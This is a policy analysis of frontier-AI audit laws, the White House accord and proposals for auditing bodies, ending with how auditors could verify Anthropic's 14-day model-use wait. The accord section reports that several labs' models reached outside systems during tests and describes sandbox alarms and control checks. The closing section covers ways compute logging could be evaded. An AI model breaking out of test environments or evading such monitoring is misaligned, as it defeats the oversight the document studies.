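An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can apply for a job there the day after finishing, so an auditor who hopes to work at a high-paying AI company has a reason not to offend it.

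An auditor must follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist. The report to the client must set out the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the access the auditor received. It must also describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, if the audit covers them. The client does not have to publish any of this.

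The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry after giving them a chance to respond, and refer cases to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

Like SB 813, AB 1405 does not require any developer to have an audit, so the CBS News headline "California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments" is misleading.

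### How the two states' laws fit together

| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No |
| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | IVO criteria by 1 January 2028; auditor registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Criteria | Section 10 of the act, including the company's own framework | State law for covered AI audits; IVOs propose their own methods for assessing risk |
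| Who supervises the auditors? | The act names nobody | Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | Registration details, but not necessarily any audit report |
| Main sanction | Penalties for the company | Loss of registration or IVO status for the auditor |

US law requires audits of company accounts and supervision of the auditors. For frontier AI, Illinois requires audits and California provides some supervision of auditors. California's supervision is lighter than that of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), because the state agency can act on complaints but does not have to inspect auditors' work regularly.

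The two systems could still support each other. An Illinois auditor could apply for IVO status in California to show its competence, and developers could prefer auditors on the California registry. But the IVO criteria may not appear until the day the Illinois duty begins, and the registry does not have to open until a year later, so companies will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much help from California.

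### Why supporters want these laws

Pritzker argued that states had to protect people because the federal government was unwilling to (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The law firm Cooley sees a broader move from relying on companies' own documents to having outsiders verify them (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

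OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, SB 315, and Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to do so. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the bill in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* for setting clear expectations on safety, transparency and accountability. OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane has since called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said that it never supported the liability shield.

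The two companies' support is some evidence that the audit is workable, since they would have to pay for it and open their records. It is weaker evidence that the audit is demanding, because both already had frameworks and experience with outside reviewers, and auditors will check them largely against promises they write themselves. The law will also make large competitors that have avoided outside review pay for the same audit.

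Anthropic has asked for more than Illinois requires. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academics to develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei had compared advanced models to aircraft and called for mandatory tests, with power to block the release of unsafe models. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own risk assessment and would generally be free to criticise the company, as long as it protected confidential information. The Illinois auditor examines compliance and gives its report to the company, which redacts and publishes it.

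Supporters of the California laws focused on who should be allowed to audit. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. The comparison supports registering auditors, but financial auditors also check accounts against standards that their clients did not write.

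### Objections from industry groups

The main complaint about the Illinois bill is that the auditors and standards it relies on do not yet exist. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026), writing for the technology trade association NetChoice, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill or at least its audit clause. Bos argued that companies would face penalties unless they found "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards." The Consumer Technology Association warned of a shortage of qualified auditors and wanted Illinois to wait for results from other states (CTA). The Computer & Communications Industry Association also asked for a veto and objected to the audit requirement (CCIA, 2026).

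Bos is right that nobody has agreed on auditing standards for frontier AI safety, and that Illinois did not create a way to develop them or to certify auditors. But an auditor can still establish from dated records whether a company published its framework, reviewed it within a year and ran the tests it promised before a release. Accountants already have general standards for checking such claims, and AB 1405 lets them use those standards. The objection is stronger for the detailed assessment of internal controls, where two competent auditors could apply different standards and reach different conclusions about the same company.

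NetChoice also argued that the cost would discourage investment and fall hardest on start-ups. The revenue threshold addresses much of this concern, because a start-up with revenue under $500 million a year does not need an audit unless its affiliates take it over the limit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, at most 0.12% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. A more thorough audit at $1 million would cost that company 0.2%. Audits also take staff time, but these sums seem unlikely to drive a developer out of Illinois.

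The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed both California bills. BSA said in *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* that the bills "put the cart before the horse" by creating a state auditing regime before the necessary infrastructure existed. OpenAI did not necessarily share this view, and it supported the stronger duty in Illinois.

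The Business Software Alliance (BSA) had explained its reasons more fully in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter on an earlier version of the bill. It argued that AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources, and that California would bypass the international bodies that normally write technical standards. It preferred requiring companies to identify and reduce the risks of their own systems through risk management programmes and impact assessments.

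The final laws meet some of these objections. The legislature delayed the registry from 2027 to 2029, and auditors must apply recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. Under SB 813, the agency must consider national and international standards and align its criteria with them where practicable. AB 1405 also sets rules of professional conduct, one of the things BSA said the field lacked. Impact assessments could help a company find problems, but outsiders could not tell from them whether the company had reported those problems honestly.

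At the same hearing, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce criticized AB 1405 more specifically, warning that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and breed distrust. That danger remains under the final law because an auditor can register by describing its own methods. The Chamber also doubted that a seven-member commission could have enough expertise to set standards for every use of AI. Legislators dropped the commission along with the planned criteria for adequate safeguards, which left auditors with less guidance.

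Another trade group, TechNet, feared a patchwork of incompatible state rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. So far, the duties on frontier developers are fairly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as its own, so a federal law limited to disclosure would not qualify.

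## The White House accord and the dispute over who sets audit standards

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement to an audit law like Illinois's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to have outsiders audit their safety controls. The signatories did not settle what standards the auditors would use or who would supervise the auditors. Officials, academics and members of Congress have proposed several bodies for these jobs. Much of their disagreement is about whether the industry or the President would be the more dangerous influence on such a body.

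### What the companies promised

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the people who signed with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. All six companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and so had six others that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon.

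The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, which federal agencies must now use as well. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
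- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company tests AI agents in an environment that should have no connection to the internet. Engineers block outgoing connections and set an alarm for any attempt to get around the block. Every week, the internal team tries to connect from inside and checks that somebody responds to the alarm. The outside auditor checks the team's records, repeats some of its attempts and decides whether the control works. The board committee reads the findings and asks whether the engineers have fixed any faults. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that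 their models reached outside systems during tests, which may be why such a short document mentions this risk.

Listed companies already have a similar structure for their accounts. Staff operate controls, internal auditors check them, an outside auditor gives an opinion, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But the outside auditor also checks the accounts against standards that the client did not write, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditor's work. The accord provides neither such standards nor such inspections. US law also requires chief executives to certify company accounts personally, while the accord does not require them to certify anything.

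The accord's auditor would also examine less than a financial auditor does. At a large listed company, the auditor gives one opinion on the internal controls and another on the accounts. An AI company's closest equivalent to accounts is its public statements about how dangerous its models are, but the accord requires the auditor to assess only the controls. A company could have a working alarm on its test environment and still publish a misleading report about its latest model, and the auditor would have no duty to check that report.

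Much would depend on how independent the board committee is. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors, so even a director with no other tie to the company needs Zuckerberg's support to stay on the board. The same problem exists in financial oversight, but there the auditor also answers to a regulator.

### Voluntary and "morally binding"

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

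Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law over time might make sense. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, said on the day that the mechanism for addressing the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

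Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls against biological misuse, the state attorney general could seek a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive their customers. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably not be penalized under them.

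The accord's title varies between accounts. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which five of the six companies also signed (all except xAI), are a useful precedent. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for, on average, only about half of what the signatories had promised in 2023.

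### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. The administration and the companies agreed on dates nine weeks later, at a meeting with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Clayton knows financial auditing well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020.

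| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

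The companies will hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are due. An auditor could spend January planning the work and getting to know the company, so this order is not necessarily a mistake. But a company might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work. California's AB 1405 will forbid some arrangements of this kind, but only from 2029 and only for audits of compliance with state law.

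The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can presumably write its own. One might require staff to investigate every alarm from a test environment within an hour, while another might allow a week. Both could receive a favourable report, and a reader who saw only the auditors' conclusions could not tell which had the better controls. The signatories also agreed in September to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, but the December timetable has no date for finishing them.

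The deadlines also don't specify how much access the auditor gets, which is left to negotiation. Anthropic gave METR much less access for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 than for its review of the risks from automated research, and either arrangement could count as hiring an external auditor.

As Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have met the deadline even if the auditor does not report until 2028. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the end of January. By then, the auditor will have had at most a few weeks, and the minimum standards may be only days old. The committee will probably have to rely on what the company's staff tell it at its first meeting.

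The auditors' role is also somewhat unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether the company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the internal team and the external auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring models would require much more than reviewing controls, because the auditor would need continuing access to the models and tests of its own. The White House may have been summarising loosely. A company that wanted a small audit would have good grounds for following the accord's wording.

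The roadmap is the only item in the timetable that a company must announce. The company does not have to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit or the results. The Reuters story named no auditor for any of the six companies, which then had four weeks left to choose one. The timetable sets no penalty for missing a date. The promise about the board committee is even weaker, since the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting.

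Even so, the December deadlines improve on the September text. A journalist can ask a company whether it hired an auditor by a given day, and a refusal to answer would be informative. If the companies keep to the timetable, their auditors will also start work a year before Illinois begins to require audits, and could use that time to find out which controls they can test.

### Criticisms and replies

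In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Weeks before the signing, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he had stressed the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. In an earlier Brookings article on the administration's AI policy, *The empty national AI policy framework*, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself." Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, which have little reason to welcome this argument.

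The deadlines announced two months after Wheeler's article support the criticism. A company can decide which controls count as technical safety controls, set the minimum standard for each, choose the auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. Even the accord's clause on models that enter systems in unintended ways relies on the company to explain what it intended.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, goes further. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and reports that she wants Congress to help regulate AI. Her verdict is too sweeping given the evidence on AI companies' safety promises. For example, METR's voluntary reviews led Anthropic to correct a factual error. But those reviews depended on the company's continued willingness to take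 part, and the accord has the same weakness.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, who published his own proposal twelve days before the signing, offers some evidence for this more hopeful view. He describes Microsoft's internal reviews of sensitive uses of AI, which have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He also argues that the European Union's AI Act copied the system of rule-making, executive review and monitoring that companies had already built. On this account,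 voluntary practice gives lawmakers a model, and they could base a law on the accord's four layers.

Gadinis's claim about the AI Act is too strong, since the Act also bans some uses of AI and sets large fines, neither of which companies would have imposed on themselves. But the general point is reasonable, as Sarbanes-Oxley also made some existing good practice compulsory. Gadinis does not think internal procedures are enough, though, because companies cannot make their own oversight credible when "nobody independent checks that the process happened". He cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to be a check on the chief executive and failed when it tried.

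Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord's promise of independent assessments but points out that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In one of Desai's examples, a developer hires a firm that helped design its controls, agrees a narrow scope with it and receives a favourable report. Customers might then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

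Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited assessors. That interest is relevant to Desai's recommendation of accreditation "where appropriate", but the gap is plain from the accord's terms.

A defender of the accord could reply that a strict definition would do harm at this stage. The signatories can hire an "auditor or evaluator", so they can choose a technical group such as METR, which might not qualify under an accreditation scheme designed for accounting or cybersecurity firms. Desai partly accepts this, and says that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

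Several of Desai's other remedies would not exclude anyone. Assessors could disclose their commercial relationships with the company before starting, state their criteria, explain their methods and list what they left out. The six companies could adopt these rules at one of their regular meetings, without waiting for a new institution. Desai also wants independent reviews of the assessors' work, which someone would have to carry out.

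Desai gives one example of how the two kinds of expertise might combine. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the AI Underwriting Company are pairing SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, such as those for security and privacy, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Assessors repeat AIUC-1's technical tests every quarter. The combination is closer to what business customers need than to an audit of a frontier developer, but it shows that an accounting body and AI specialists can agree on a joint method.

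### Who would write the standards

At present, the companies would write the audit standards. AI executives had already offered to help set standards at the G7 summit in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) reports that they asked governments to share some oversight with them through a common standard-setting framework. The article recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the results. The accord included neither condition. Its regular meetings resemble those of the early international accounting committee, which Gadinis called "a club".

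Gadinis wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors to verify that each company has followed it. He models this on the boards that write accounting standards.

The Treasury instead wants a "FINRA for AI" that would report to a Treasury official, a plan Gadinis mentions only to reject. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them with its own examiners and punishes those that break the rules.

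*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws.

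The table compares the three approaches. Where the proposals don't specify details, it shows how the institution they are modelled on works, or how a government department normally would work.

| | Independent standards board (Gadinis) | Industry body modelled on FINRA | Federal regulator (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Trustees of a foundation, with public authorities able to block appointments | At FINRA, member firms elect some governors and the board appoints the rest; the AI body would report to a Treasury official | The President, or officials the President can dismiss |
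| Who pays? | The foundation pays salaries, but someone has to fund the foundation | Member companies, through fees | Normally taxpayers, through Congress |
| Who can punish a company? | Not the board; a government or regulator would have to require the standard | The body itself, by fines, suspension or expulsion, with government review | The government, including by blocking a dangerous model |
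| Who checks companies? | Separate auditors | At FINRA, its own examiners | Government evaluations |

### How an independent board could lose its independence

Gadinis wants standards written outside government because he fears political control. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and by his account the ruling left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis concludes that any federal AI regulator would work for a President who could fire its head at will.

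If an AI board copied the international accounting board's independence rules, an OpenAI executive could not sit on it while still at OpenAI. Those rules might not be enough, because many of the best-qualified people in AI own shares in the companies they have worked for. An AI board would also have to decide whether its members must sell those shares, and how soon they could return to the industry.

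Companies could also influence the board through the foundation's funding. If the foundation depended on donations, the obvious donors would be the few large companies that the board's standards govern, and one of them could threaten to stop donating over a rule it disliked. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely solved this problem for US accounting standards by requiring listed companies to pay a fee that supports the board that writes them. An AI board could have a similar fee, but only if Congress or a state passed a law to impose it.

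A board outside government can still give in to political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission pressed the international accounting board to change its rules so that banks could avoid recording some losses. The board did so quickly, without its usual public consultation. Its members had no personal stake in the banks, but they knew that European leaders could stop using their standards.

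That threat worked because an accounting standard has force only where a government requires it. AI companies could likewise ignore an independent board's standard unless a government required it. Gadinis compares auditors to inspectors and writes that California had just "registered" them, but the state's registry does not have to open until 2029, and California does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Illinois does require audits, and its legislature could amend the law to name such a board's standard, which would give auditors a better benchmark than the company's own framework.

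Standards could also take too long to write. The international board issued its standard on insurance contracts in 2017, twenty years after its predecessor began the project. An AI board would have to work much faster, perhaps by starting with simple requirements, such as keeping dated records of tests, and leaving disputed danger thresholds for later.

### The case for and against an AI version of FINRA

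A body like FINRA would have a large advantage over both the accord and Gadinis's plan, because companies would not choose their own examiners. They would pay fees into a common fund, and the body would assign the examiners. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this could matter a great deal. A private body could also pay higher salaries than the government, which would help it recruit people who understand frontier models.

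But FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend any one of them without risking much of its income. If the six signatories paid equal fees to an AI body, each would provide about 17% of its income, above the 10% or 15% at which people in other fields start to question an auditor's independence. A law could make membership compulsory, as it is for most American brokers, but the body would still regulate a handful of companies that supplied its money, most of its expertise and possibly some of its governors.

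Industry figures can hold senior positions in such bodies while breaking the rules undetected. Bernard Madoff, who confessed in 2008 to running an enormous investment fraud, had served on the board of governors of FINRA's predecessor. His case shows how close a self-regulator can be to the people it regulates, though it does not prove that the position protected him, and the SEC missed the fraud too.

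Large members could also turn the rules against smaller competitors. Six of the world's richest AI developers might agree on an audit that costs several million dollars a year, more than a new company could afford. Desai also warns that standards have to be practical for small developers. A revenue threshold like the $500 million one used by California and Illinois would reduce this danger.

A private body can punish companies only under government supervision. The SEC can review FINRA's penalties, and in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. In the Treasury's version, a Treasury official would supervise the body. Gadinis objects that the President could fire that official, so the body might be open to pressure from both its members and the White House.

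### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

A federal regulator could compel a company to act without its agreement, and the bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model. According to Transformer, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would let a regulator evaluate and block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would have none to consult beforehand and auditors would still lack an agreed measure of adequate safeguards.

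Taxpayer funding would free such a regulator from depending on company fees, though companies could still influence it by lobbying Congress over its budget or by offering its staff better-paid jobs. Political control is a greater risk. An office in the Commerce Department would answer to a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss, so a President could press it to approve a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. Presidents could dismiss cabinet secretaries before *Slaughter* too, but if Gadinis reads the ruling correctly, Congress can no longer avoid this risk by creating a more independent commission.

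But the executive branch already has some of this power. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls this a "kill switch" and argues that a new federal law would matter little while the administration kept it, because officials could bypass the law with arbitrary letters. It also argues that Congress should limit federal standards for reducing risk to cybersecurity, biological threats and loss of control.

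This weakens Gadinis's case against a regulator. Keeping standards away from federal officials would not protect AI companies from presidential pressure, since the President can already use export controls against them. A law could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now if it specified when the government may block a model, required the government to give reasons and let the company appeal to a court. But it would also have to restrict the use of export controls to block models.

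The same power also makes the accord less voluntary than it looks. What happened to Anthropic in June gives companies a reason to hire their auditors on time, even though the text contains no penalty. But that pressure depends on what the administration wants, and it would not help an auditor whose findings embarrassed a company the White House favoured.

Congress could divide the work among several bodies. An independent board could write the standards, a supervisor like the one Brundage and colleagues propose could inspect the auditors, and a federal or state regulator could punish companies that failed to comply. US financial reporting divides the work roughly this way. The division makes it harder for any one company or official to control the whole system, but the protection is limited. The SEC was recently able to replace nearly all of the PCAOB's board within a year.

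## Two safety commitments traced through each arrangement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic promised to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training it. In August 2025, OpenAI published its judgement that gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and train further, falls below the High level of danger in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. That judgement still matters because OpenAI can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Dated records could show whether Anthropic kept its promise, but OpenAI's judgement has to be checked another way, because no record can show how dangerous gpt-oss-120b might become in the hands of a skilled attacker.

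Nobody appears to have checked Anthropic's promise yet, and Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. We can therefore only use each arrangement's rules to infer what a checker would find. METR's 2025 review of the gpt-oss tests is the main exception.

### What Anthropic promised and how it could stretch the terms

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI and described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following them voluntarily. One principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better successors. Under such a law, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait "as an experiment". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed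 limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this wait, and links its shortness to pressure from investors. Anthropic had listed its shares that month.

Anthropic promises that for 14 days "after training" each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Each of these quoted phrases leaves room for interpretation.

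A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and then refines it, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. If Anthropic counted from the end of the first stage, the 14 days might run out before the model was finished. Read literally, the commitment would also let a team use a promising checkpoint while training continued, because the wait would not have started. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong forum post by annawang (2026), suggests a tighter rule. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer had filed its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. With the hash on file, the developer could not backdate the start of the wait or swap in another model.

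Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. annawang suggests applying the wait to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Small gains would then count together, though someone would still have to define "substantially". *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes another option, limiting researchers to models no more capable than those the company had trained a set time earlier.

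The word "aimed" may be the easiest to stretch. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic used its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily in-house for coding, agentic work and data generation. Suppose a safety team has a new model write thousands of test questions during the wait, and another team later trains a successor on them. The safety team could honestly say that it had not aimed to improve capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also serves safety, but they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

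### The records that would settle it

Once Anthropic and a checker had agreed on the definitions, a few kinds of record could answer most of the question:

- the model's registration, with the date training ended and a hash of its weights;
- access permissions, showing which staff, programs and AI agents could use the model, and from when;
- usage logs, showing who used it and for what;
- compute logs, showing what every chip was doing during the 14 days;
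- training records for the next model, showing which earlier models had written its code or data.

Dean and Larsen propose a log that would connect several of these records. Each entry for internal use of a model would list the account, the model, the time window and any AI research jobs the model launched. A checker could search for the new model's name between two dates and trace each use to the work it supported.

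That search would miss anything the company had kept out of the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that checking such a delay requires accounting for all the company's computing power, because staff could run the restricted model on chips the auditor did not know about. They could also have a version sold to customers do the research and bring the results back inside. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could limit errors in such accounts to about 6%, even if a company were trying to cheat. At a company with 100,000 chips, that is 6,000 chips. An error of that size would hardly affect an estimate of research computing power, but a small team would probably need far fewer chips to use one new model for a fortnight.

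### Who would discover a broken wait

Suppose that in 2028, when the Illinois law is fully in force, Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. The wait should last until 15 March, but on 6 March a research team has the model write code for training its successor.

Outsiders would probably see nothing, because companies rarely announce the day they finish training a model and may never release it, as Anthropic said of Model 2. The public would depend on a leak or on the company's own account. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists Anthropic's past safety goals, with the dates it set each one and considered it complete. A similar page for the wait would help readers notice a change in the terms, but Anthropic would still be reporting on itself.

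Critics have so far asked whether 14 days is long enough, which they can judge without records. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and considers the resulting 84-day delay hopelessly inadequate. Lifland, of the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, is more positive in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support for Lifland's. In their analysis, the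 effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A compliance reviewer could discover the breach from the permissions and logs, but might not look for it, because Anthropic's yearly review covers the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy and Amodei made this promise in an essay. Amodei hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic added the wait to the policy, the reviewer could report that a team had used the model on 6 March, nine days early. The company would find out at the next review, up to a year later. The public might never find out, because the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

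Embedded evaluators could be much faster. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outsiders who have similar access to employees, and he wants such evaluators to verify that safety practices work as described. One of them might notice the team's work on the day it happened and could publish the finding, subject to Anthropic's right to remove sensitive details. Anthropic would face embarrassment and difficult questions from its staff, but no automatic penalty.

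SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which presumably does not include an essay by its chief executive. If Anthropic added the wait to its framework, the California attorney general could seek a penalty for any breach. But the company could later remove the wait, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, more than twice as long as the wait itself. If it dropped the rule on 1 March, staff could use the new model immediately, and the public might not find out until the end of the month.

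SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers essays, but breaking a promise does not make it a false statement. The attorney general would probably have to show that Anthropic never intended to keep the promise, or later falsely claimed to have kept it. Shareholders might also sue over such a false claim. But the attorney general would first need to hear about the breach. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California must let both developers and the public report critical safety incidents, but early use of a model would not normally qualify as one. An engineer on the research team might fall outside SB 53's narrow whistleblower protection.

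An Illinois auditor would have a better chance of finding the breach if the framework included the wait. The auditor's right to relevant materials should cover access permissions and usage logs. The auditor would then have to decide whether the team's work was a material deviation. An afternoon of coding might not be, but a week of experiments probably would. If the audit finished in December 2028, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted report by January 2029, about ten months after the breach. The Illinois attorney general could then seek a penalty.

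At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's rules on access and get a written statement that staff had followed them. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about computing power on trust. The auditor could therefore conclude only that nothing in the documents contradicted the promise. The auditor would not learn of the breach on 6 March unless someone mentioned it in an interview.

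An AAL-2 auditor could check the promise against compute records, sampled logs and interviews. Brundage and colleagues write that such an auditor could conclude, for example, that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. The wait is a similar gate for internal use, so an auditor could reach the same kind of conclusion about it.

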